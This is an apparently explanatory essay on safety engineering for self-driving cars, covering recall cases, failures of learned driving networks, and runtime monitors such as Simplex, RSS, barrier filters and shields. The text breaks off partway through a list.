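On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The rule after such a collision was to leave the traffic lane. This is sensible after many minor crashes, so a reviewer could easily approve the rule on reading it. The rule didn't account for a person under the car, and Cruise corrected this only after the crash, by making its cars stay where they are in such circumstances.

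Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver, so test driving was unlikely to reveal the fault.

#### Why reading misses the missing case

Reviewers can compare each line of code with its requirement, but they can't find a missing case this way because no line corresponds to it. Somebody has to ask what else could trigger the rule, as the Boeing engineer did. Readable logic helps more reliably after a crash, when investigators already know which situation to look for.

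In all three accidents, the rule's input was also wrong: a false sensor reading, an unstable classification and a misjudged impact. Engineers therefore have to examine a written rule together with the ways its inputs can fail, which for the Uber car included mistakes by its perception software.

### Learned behaviour outside the training data

#### Distribution shift

A network produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training constrains its behaviour only near the examples. The functions $x$ and $x^2$ agree at 0 and 1, but at 3 they give 3 and 9. Similarly, two driving networks can match the same recordings and then steer differently in a scene the recordings don't include.

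Benchmarks only roughly measure how much a learned planner's performance drops when scenes differ from its training data. The imitation-trained Diffusion Planner scores far lower on interPlan's altered scenes than on nuPlan, but so does PDM-Closed, which has no training data. Much of PDM-Closed's drop must therefore come from harder scenes or limits in its design.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in conditions such as glare or airborne material that obscured the view. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla had added software to detect when their images were degraded. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

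Tesla's analysis found that an updated version of the software that checks visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. A failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes without a mileage figure, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. NHTSA does not specify whether the visibility software is hand-written or learned.

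#### Shortcuts

A network can also learn to give the right answers on its training data for the wrong reason. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a recorder saves ten examples a second. In 299 of the 300 examples, the correct next action is to stay still. A network that only repeats the car's current speed would be right in 99.7% of these examples, but the car would never pull away.

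*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana et al., 2019) reports this "inertia problem" in simulated cars trained by imitation, which sometimes stopped and did not start again. An open-loop test can miss the shortcut because the recorded car pulls away whatever the network outputs.

Models that combine images and language can also rely on shortcuts. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models on questions about driving scenes, using clear images, images with 15 kinds of degradation, and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even without an image, apparently by drawing on the wording of the question and general knowledge. The test did not involve steering, so it does not measure crash risk, but a developer who checked only whether the answers sounded right could miss a failed camera.

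#### Small changes to the input

Some failures need only tiny changes, provided that somebody chooses them carefully. For a simple network whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, the largest effect comes from moving every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\text{change in score} = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

If all $n$ weights have the same size $w$, an attacker who changes each input by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon n w$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. For an image with 150,528 inputs, the attacker's changes move the score about 390 times as far as random ones, so a network can pass a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

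Attacks on real cars are harder because the camera captures a sign many times. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks against the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions, but overall success was much lower than earlier academic tests suggested. One likely reason is that many of the systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

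With such a memory, an attacker has to hide the sign in every frame. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding it in each frame, the chance of hiding it in 50 frames in a row would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. In practice the same sticker appears in every frame, so the frames are not independent, which helps explain how some attacks still succeed every time.

Small input changes can also flip the output of a written rule. If a car brakes whenever the time to collision is under two seconds, a slight measurement error at 2.01 seconds can trigger braking. But an engineer knows where that boundary lies and can add a margin. In a neural network that processes camera images, nobody can point to the boundary between "stop sign" and "no stop sign" in the same way.

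### Two American investigations

#### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's vehicles began failing to do so when an update interfered with an existing feature. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how two parts of the software interacted.

Waymo's cars have a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. Some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in the way and drove on. In the incident that prompted the first federal investigation, the car drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, according to NHTSA.

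Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars now prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

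NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Opening the investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Without that total, or the number of buses the cars met, outsiders cannot tell how much the fix helped.

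At least one later incident involved a different kind of mistake, made by a remote worker. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Changing the car's priorities would not have corrected the worker's answer.

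Waymo did not disclose in the recall filing whether the interacting parts were learned or hand-written. The prediction method was probably learned, since Waymo relies heavily on neural networks, and the feature for priority vehicles could be either. The case is therefore evidence about updating a complicated system, and only weak evidence against either learned or rule-based methods.

#### Tesla and traffic violations

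In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using Full Self Driving (FSD), which a driver must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, and covers about 2.9 million cars. Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes.

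Some cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, though NHTSA does not say what it changed.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash-related reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla what caused each crash, whether the system had perceived the signals correctly, and how the system handles conflicts between its map and its cameras. Electrek reported that the investigation was still running in March 2026.

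Neither of these NHTSA documents gives a cause. The end-to-end network can't be assumed to be responsible, because the investigation covers all versions of FSD and Tesla introduced that network only in 2024. A car that stops at a red light and then sets off might have misread the signal, followed one meant for another lane, or learned to do so from recordings of human drivers, and each of these faults would need a different repair.

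### Editing a rule and retraining a network

Retraining has side effects because many situations share the same weights. Suppose a small network computes a braking score from three features: a large vehicle ahead, flashing lights and an extended stop arm. A school bus has all three, and its score is 0.9 too low. A training step raises each weight by 0.3, which corrects the score.

A tow truck at the roadside has the first two features, so its score also rises, by 0.6. The car may now stop behind tow trucks for no good reason. In this simple kind of network, a training step on scene $a$ changes the score for scene $b$ by

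$$\Delta(b) = \eta\, e\, \big(\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)\big)$$

where $e$ is the error on scene $a$, $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\phi$ lists the features of each scene. The last term measures how much the two scenes have in common.

A large network's features come from training, and most have no name, so engineers cannot read the network to work out which other scenes it will handle differently after retraining. They can mix old examples into the new training data and rerun earlier tests. This protects the behaviours that the examples and tests cover, but the network can still start to mishandle a tow truck that appears in neither.

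A written rule to stay stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out would not affect how a car responds to tow trucks, but it could conflict with another rule. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus, the car must either stay stopped or make way. Waymo's description of its fix suggests that the car would stay, which is probably right when children are crossing, but engineers have to settle such conflicts each time they change a priority.

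Even a small software fix can take a long time to put into service. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each high reading, and to leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The 737 MAX was out of service for about 20 months while Boeing and regulators also reviewed the wider flight-control software, pilot training and procedures. Waymo, by contrast, finished installing its school-bus fix 18 days after deciding on it, but NHTSA is still asking whether it was adequate.

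When neither kind of repair is ready, a company can restrict where the vehicle drives. Waymo did this in November 2026 after its cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars and switched off freeway driving while it worked on a permanent remedy.

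The second recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed in software. Restricting the service loses the company business, but engineers can do it before they understand a fault, and it works for both learned and hand-written logic.

### What each method gives up

A rule-based method does not protect against sensor failures that nobody listed. Once engineers know about a failure, they can often add a direct check, such as comparing two sensors. A learned method can combine many weak clues and may tolerate the loss of one, but engineers cannot know exactly which input changes will alter its decision. Tesla's low-visibility crashes suggest that detecting bad input can be difficult.

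Written logic lacks a suitable response to situations its developers did not foresee. PDM-Closed, for instance, cannot get around crashed cars that block its lane, and Cruise's routine responded harmfully because it treated an unfamiliar crash as a familiar one. A learned policy may drive sensibly through a scene that nobody described, as the self-play planners sometimes do, but its developers cannot be sure that it will unless they have tested something close to that scene.

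Written rules have their clearest advantage when requirements change. When Wales lowered its default speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 mph in 2023, a planner that reads the limit from a map would have needed only an updated map. A network that had learned its speed from older recordings would have kept driving at about 30. Some limits also change during the day. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast while school-zone limits are in force.

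Learned methods can recover part of this flexibility if designers make the requirement an input, as GIGAFLOW does with its reward weights. Engineers can then adjust only the requirements they included before training. A new kind of sign or a new duty towards emergency vehicles would still need more training or a written rule that overrides the network.

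## A learned controller supervised by written rules: how it works

In the simplest kind of hybrid architecture, a network drives the vehicle, and a written rule replaces the network's action when it would put the vehicle in danger. Engineers then hope to verify only the rule's software, which is much smaller than the network. Lui Sha gave this idea its standard form, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

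### The Simplex architecture

Simplex dates from the 1990s and was meant for factories and defence systems, whose operators often kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could shut down the whole system. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, point out that the usual protection made upgrades harder. A plant would run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the old ones outvoted the new ones, so the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded a majority, a bug in the new version could bring down the plant.

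Simplex uses two controllers with different roles instead of a vote. The complex controller performs better, but engineers can verify only the simple one, which serves as the fallback. A monitor lets the complex controller run as long as the fallback could still recover the system. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping one algorithm's safety while gaining another's features.

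Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using the example of sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but it is short enough to prove correct. A faster program may contain bugs. The system allows the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any, and then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and a person could even replace the fast program.

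A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking the state that the command would lead to. If the fallback could still stabilise the vehicle from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

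### Conditions for a guarantee

Simplex keeps the vehicle safe however badly the network behaves, if the vehicle starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe from then on. Let $R$ be the set of such states. At each check, the monitor accepts the network's action only if the vehicle will still be in $R$ at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the vehicle is still in $R$, so it can keep the vehicle safe.

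Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the network can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks, the car could travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 10.4 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to braking while the gap is still at least 11.4 metres.

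The guarantee depends on three conditions:

1. **The monitor sees the true state.** If it overestimates the gap by 2 metres, the brakes come on at 9.4 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 2.4 metres per second.
2. **The fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over.** On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², braking from 11.4 metres ends in a collision at about 5.6 metres per second. Cruise's pull-over routine failed this condition in a different way, because leaving the lane was dangerous with a person under the car.
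3. **The switch happens in time.** Uber's test car covered about 19 metres during its programmed one-second wait.

The third condition depends partly on computer engineering. A faulty program can use up the processor's time, so Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software higher priority. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback. Such corruption would undermine all three conditions.

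The first condition is much harder to meet in a car than in a factory. The 1995 report assumes that the controllers can observe the state of the plant, which is reasonable for the temperature of a tank. A car's monitor usually gets the positions of other road users from neural networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that perception errors carry over into the scene description that later components rely on. They want perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that a monitor does not use a guess as if it were a fact.

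### Aksjonov and Kyrki's left turn

Aksjonov and Kyrki built a small system of this kind to support their case for combining rules with learning. In the CARLA driving simulator, their car turns left across the path of one oncoming car, which has priority and never yields. The car should cross as fast as it can without a collision, preferably without stopping, and without accelerating or cornering too hard.

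The learned controller is a network with three layers of 128 units. It receives six numbers, the position and speed of each car, and sets the accelerator. Conventional controllers steer the car and operate the brake. The network can slow the car only by easing off the accelerator, so every use of the brake comes from the written rules.

#### The braking rule

The monitor uses the point where the two paths cross. For each car it computes the time to reach that point:

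$$\text{time to reach} = \frac{\text{distance to the crossing point}}{\text{speed}}$$

A turning car that is 12 metres away and moving at 6 metres per second will arrive in two seconds, while an oncoming car that is 40 metres away and moving at 8 metres per second will arrive in five. The monitor compares the three-second difference with a threshold to determine whether the turning car has time to cross first.

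If there is too little time, the monitor computes the car's stopping distance, $v^2/2a$. At the speed limit of 25 km/h, with braking at 5 m/s², this is 4.8 metres. If a slippery road reduced the braking to 3 m/s², it would be 8.0 metres. The monitor has to brake before the remaining distance falls below the stopping distance, to stop the car just short of the crossing point.

Aksjonov and Kyrki reverse the comparison when they describe this rule, saying that the car brakes when its stopping distance is smaller than the remaining distance. A car that followed this literally would brake while it was still far away and stop braking once it was too close. The mistake is presumably only in the text, since the simulated car reached the intersection without braking. A reader can find this kind of mistake in a written rule but not in a network's weights.

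#### Training with a penalty

The network trained by reinforcement learning for 1.2 million steps. It earned reward for driving close to the speed limit, staying near the middle of its path and keeping acceleration within 5 m/s² along the road and 3 m/s² sideways. It lost 25 points at every step in which the monitor applied the brake.

The monitor was also active during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a car has to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing, which is unacceptable on a real road. With the monitor in place, the network can learn from emergency stops instead.

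Aksjonov and Kyrki show three runs with the trained network. In the first, the oncoming car arrived late, and the network drove across in front of it, well below the speed limit and with sideways acceleration at the edge of its limit. In the second, the network slowed down to let the oncoming car pass but did not stop. In the third, it also gave way, but stopped very briefly. The monitor did not apply the brake in any of the three runs.

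They then trained a second network without the 25-point penalty. This network learned to rely on the monitor for braking. When it had to give way, it drove on until the monitor braked the car to a full stop, which was less comfortable and wasted energy. The penalty therefore matters for comfort and efficiency, but in this run the monitor's rule was enough to prevent a collision.

#### What the experiment did not test

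The experiment shows that the combination can work in a very simple setting. There was only one other car, and the monitor knew both cars' exact positions and speeds, so the setup automatically met the first condition for a guarantee. Aksjonov and Kyrki acknowledge that the case is simple and that the method depends on an accurate monitor and fallback. They report only training curves and four single runs, which are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

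They also did not compare the system with a controller that used only rules, so their premise that rules work poorly with several requirements remains untested. For a single oncoming car at steady speed, a simple rule looks quite promising. If the crossing point is 14 metres away and the other car will have cleared it in four seconds, the turning car can arrive at that moment by driving at 3.5 metres per second. The learned controller may well be better when several cars approach from different directions, but the experiment did not include that case.

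### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The left-turn rule covers one manoeuvre at one intersection, but a monitor for general driving needs a definition of danger that applies to many situations. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can use it to check a network.

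RSS is designed to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It does not cover every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five common-sense rules, which include not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited.

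For one car following another, the safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case. The front car brakes at its hardest, $b_f$, while the rear car accelerates at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$ for the whole response time and then brakes at only $b_r$.

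Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one:

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40 \text{ metres}$$

If the rear car can also count on braking at 8 m/s², the distance falls to about 13 metres. Changing the braking assumption therefore shortens the gap from two seconds to about two-thirds of a second. Other drivers would probably cut into the longer gap repeatedly, and the car would have to drop back each time.

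The shorter gap is safe only if the assumptions hold. If the front car braked harder than assumed, at 10 m/s², a 13-metre gap would be about five metres too short. Engineers could protect against this by assuming the front car can stop instantly, but the safe distance would then rise from 13 to about 38 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

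#### Why the rear car never hits the front one

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must carry out a "proper response". It may continue as before for the response time, without exceeding the assumed acceleration, and must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof covers the journey one episode at a time. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it equals the safe distance, which by definition is enough for the proper response to avoid a collision. The episode ends with a safe gap, and the same argument applies to the next episode. The proof assumes that the front car neither brakes harder than $b_f$ nor reverses.

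When several cars are nearby, the monitor computes the highest permitted acceleration for each one separately and uses the lowest of these values, which takes little computation. Engineers have to choose the rules carefully, because if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, this could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

A separate formula covers cars driving towards each other, where both have to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety theorems for both the same-direction and the opposite-direction case. It treats them separately because it assumes that a car has to stop and change gear before switching from one to the other.

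The two-second braking rule in *NeuroNCAP* brakes needlessly behind a car moving at the same speed and too late for one approaching head-on. RSS corrects both faults. If both cars travel at 10 metres per second in the same direction, RSS requires a gap of only 14.1 metres, given the values above and rear braking of 4 m/s². If they approach head-on at that speed and both brake at 4 m/s², RSS starts braking at about 41 metres instead of 20. However, RSS has four numbers that must be justified, while the two-second rule has only one.

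### Control barrier functions

A monitor can also adjust the network's action slightly instead of replacing it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a way to do this with cars in mind. Engineers describe the vehicle's motion as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action, such as braking or steering. They also choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available action satisfies

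$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Under the inequality, $h$ can fall quickly while it is large but only slowly as it approaches zero, so the vehicle can get close to the edge of the safe set but never cross it. Engineers choose the positive number $\gamma$.

At each moment, the safety filter looks for the action closest to the network's proposal that satisfies the inequality:

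$$\text{minimise } \|u - u_{\text{network}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality}$$

If the proposal already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. This kind of problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

For example, suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Let $h$ be the gap minus the stopping distance, $h = d - v^2/10$. The inequality limits the acceleration to at most $5(\gamma h/v - 1)$. The table gives the highest acceleration the filter allows at 10 m/s, with negative numbers for braking.

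| Gap to obstacle | $\gamma = 0.5$ per second | $\gamma = 2$ per second |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 m | 0 m/s² | 15 m/s² (no real limit) |
| 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With the lower value, the car must not accelerate once it is 30 metres away, and it has to brake gently soon after. With the higher value, the network can choose almost any action until the car is about 15 metres away. Both settings are safe if the model is right, and both require full braking at 10 metres.

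#### Where barrier filters go wrong

The filter needs an accurate model of the vehicle. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², no available action satisfies the inequality at 10 metres. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety requirements and the limits of brakes or steering in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For systems with linear equations of motion, they derive tests that engineers can use to find in advance the states in which the filter always has a solution. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) study how well the method tolerates errors in the equations of motion in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*.

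A filter can also keep a vehicle safe but stop it from reaching its goal. Suppose an obstacle stands exactly between a robot and its goal. The network outputs a command to drive straight ahead, the filter removes the forward motion, and the robot stays stopped in front of the obstacle indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and paths that keep moving away from the goal. It assumes a controller that would always reach its goal without the filter, so the filter causes these failures.

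### Shields from temporal logic

Some requirements concern the order of events, which a distance formula cannot express. Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. For example,

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{red} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\,\text{enter})$$

means that always ($\mathbf{G}$), if the light is red, the car does not enter the junction at the next step ($\mathbf{X}$).

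*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how a computer can turn such formulas into a monitor called a shield. Engineers supply the formula and a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states. The computer then treats driving as a game in which the surroundings move and the vehicle responds. It finds the states from which the vehicle can avoid violating the formula forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits only actions that keep the vehicle in those states.

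Because of this, the shield must account for later steps as well as the next one. For example, suppose a vehicle is moving along a row of cells towards a cliff. Its speed is the number of cells it covers in each step, and before each step it can raise or lower its speed by one. At speed 3 it needs three cells to stop, because it covers two, then one, then none. If six cells remain, it may keep its speed, since three will be left afterwards. If five remain, keeping its speed would leave only two, so the shield forbids it, even though the next step would not take the vehicle over the edge.

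Engineers can place the shield before the learned controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions for the controller to choose from, or after it, where it replaces any unsafe action the controller chooses with a safe one. Both arrangements work during training and in use. The amount of computation needed to build the shield depends on the formula and the simplified model, and hardly at all on the network or its size.

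The simplified model must allow for everything that the real surroundings can do. If it leaves out ice on the road, the guarantee does not hold on ice. If engineers make the model coarse to cover everything, the shield forbids actions that would have been safe. With cells ten metres long, for instance, the shield has to allow for a car being anywhere in its cell.

Shields handle only requirements whose violation becomes visible after a finite time, such as not running a red light. The requirement that the car eventually reach its destination does not qualify, because however long the car has been waiting, it could still arrive later.

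### Checking each decision on the road

A shield's designers have to work out every case in advance. Online reachability uses the same reachability analysis as closed-loop proofs, but runs it while the vehicle drives and only for the present situation. The computer finds the states that the vehicle could reach over the next few seconds and removes those in which it would overlap with another road user. If no states remain for some moment in that period, the proposed action cannot be carried out safely.

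In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) use this method to supervise a large language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o in most tests. A program describes the traffic in words, and the model ranks three combinations of speed and lane. SANDRA translates each combination into temporal logic and can add traffic rules in the same form. It then checks the combinations in ranked order and uses the first that passes. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan that brings it to a stop or another state in which it can remain safe.

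In one German street scene, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and the user had told the model to drive faster. The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, which SANDRA rejected because no collision-free state remained after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, changing lane at the same speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passed the collision check. But when Lin and colleagues added rules on safe distance, needless braking and speed, it failed too. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it carried out its fail-safe plan.

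#### Results in dense traffic

Lin and colleagues compared SANDRA with DiLu, the language-model driver from the ADRD tests, in the same simulator, highway-env. DiLu has no formal check. The table gives the results for four lanes and the denser of two traffic levels. "Likely" means SANDRA assumed each car would follow its most probable path, and "possible" means it allowed for everything the other cars could do within set limits. The rule columns show the average number of steps that complied, out of 30 in each run.

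| System | Runs without collision | Safe distance kept | No needless braking | Distance travelled | Fail-safe actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 14.7 | 94.8 m | – |
| SANDRA, likely | 73.3% | 17.5 | 19.5 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SANDRA, likely, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 27.2 | 26.3 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, possible | 100% | 21.4 | 14.3 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SANDRA, possible, with traffic rules | 100% | 27.7 | 23.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

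Allowing for every possible movement eliminated collisions. Collisions still occurred when the system relied on likely paths, despite frequent emergency braking, because the fail-safe plan sometimes had no safe action left by the time another car did something unexpected. This violates the second condition for Simplex, since the fallback took over too late to prevent a collision.

The collision check alone reduced progress only slightly. The car covered 88.6 metres, compared with 94.8 for DiLu, whose figure includes only the 16 of its 30 runs that ended without a crash. Adding the traffic rules shortened the distance to about 70 metres and raised the share of emergency actions to a quarter. Part of this comes from the simulator, which often starts the car so close to the one in front that it has to brake hard.

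Each run lasted only six seconds, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every car. The 30 runs used ten starting situations three times each. By the rule of three, even 30 independent runs without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below about 10% per run. The mathematical argument is better evidence for safety, but it holds only for movements within the assumed limits.

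As in closed-loop proofs, the computed set of reachable states is somewhat larger than the true one. An empty set therefore proves that an action is unsafe, but a non-empty set does not prove that a safe path exists. The fail-safe plan, which SANDRA computes in parallel, has to cover cases where no safe path exists despite a non-empty set.

Checking took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to make its suggestions. A smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane without a language model was slower than checking three, but faster than waiting for the model. The written check would therefore find a safe action without the language model, which adds a preference among the actions and the ability to follow spoken wishes.

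### Switching, correcting and caution

Switching and minimal correction make a car behave differently on the same road. In the obstacle example, a Simplex monitor does not intervene until the gap is about 11.4 metres, then brakes at the full 5 m/s². A barrier filter with $\gamma = 0.5$ begins to limit the car at 30 metres, but its first corrections are barely noticeable. "Minimal" refers to the size of each correction, and a filter may make many more corrections than a switch would.

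Many industrial safety filters start from a set of states within which the controller can always keep the system, and usually intervene only at the edge of that set. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) convert such a set into a barrier function, so that one setting determines how early the filter acts. They also offer a learned approximation for slow computers, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

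Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compare the main designs in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* and find drawbacks in all of them. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can turn a barrier filter's correction on and off rapidly, which wears out brakes and steering. Online reachability is precise about the present situation, but its calculations may not finish in time on a small computer. SANDRA's average of 0.033 seconds does not show that they always will, because a guarantee needs a limit on the slowest case.

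Another design blends the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. This makes the handover smooth, but the blended command can be worse than either original. If the network steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the car straight into the tree.

Simplex avoids these problems, but it depends on how well engineers know the set $R$ of states from which the fallback can rescue the vehicle. The monitor switches too late if their estimate is too large, and unnecessarily if it is too small, which loses some of the performance the network was meant to provide. If engineers calculated $R$ for a wet road, with braking at 3 m/s², the car in the example would brake about 17 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry day when 10 metres would be enough.

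Jäger and colleagues reduce this excess caution by calculating several such sets in advance for different conditions and choosing among them during operation. They tested this on a wheeled robot that followed a path under a controller trained by imitation. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. They also let the monitor choose among several fallbacks, since one may recover from states that another cannot.

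Besides being too cautious, a monitor can check for too few kinds of fault. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required stop or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. When the monitor also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission, the car completed 73%. The fallback then activated more often, about 5.4 times per run instead of 1.4, and the car still entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, compared with 31% before.

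## Whether a hybrid design carries the assurance over

The safety argument for a hybrid is that if assessors have certified the fallback and the monitor (or checker), and the monitor can veto every unsafe action, then the network can do no harm and nobody needs to certify it.

This works only if four things are true:

1. Engineers can verify the checker and the fallback.
2. The checker recognises every unsafe action.
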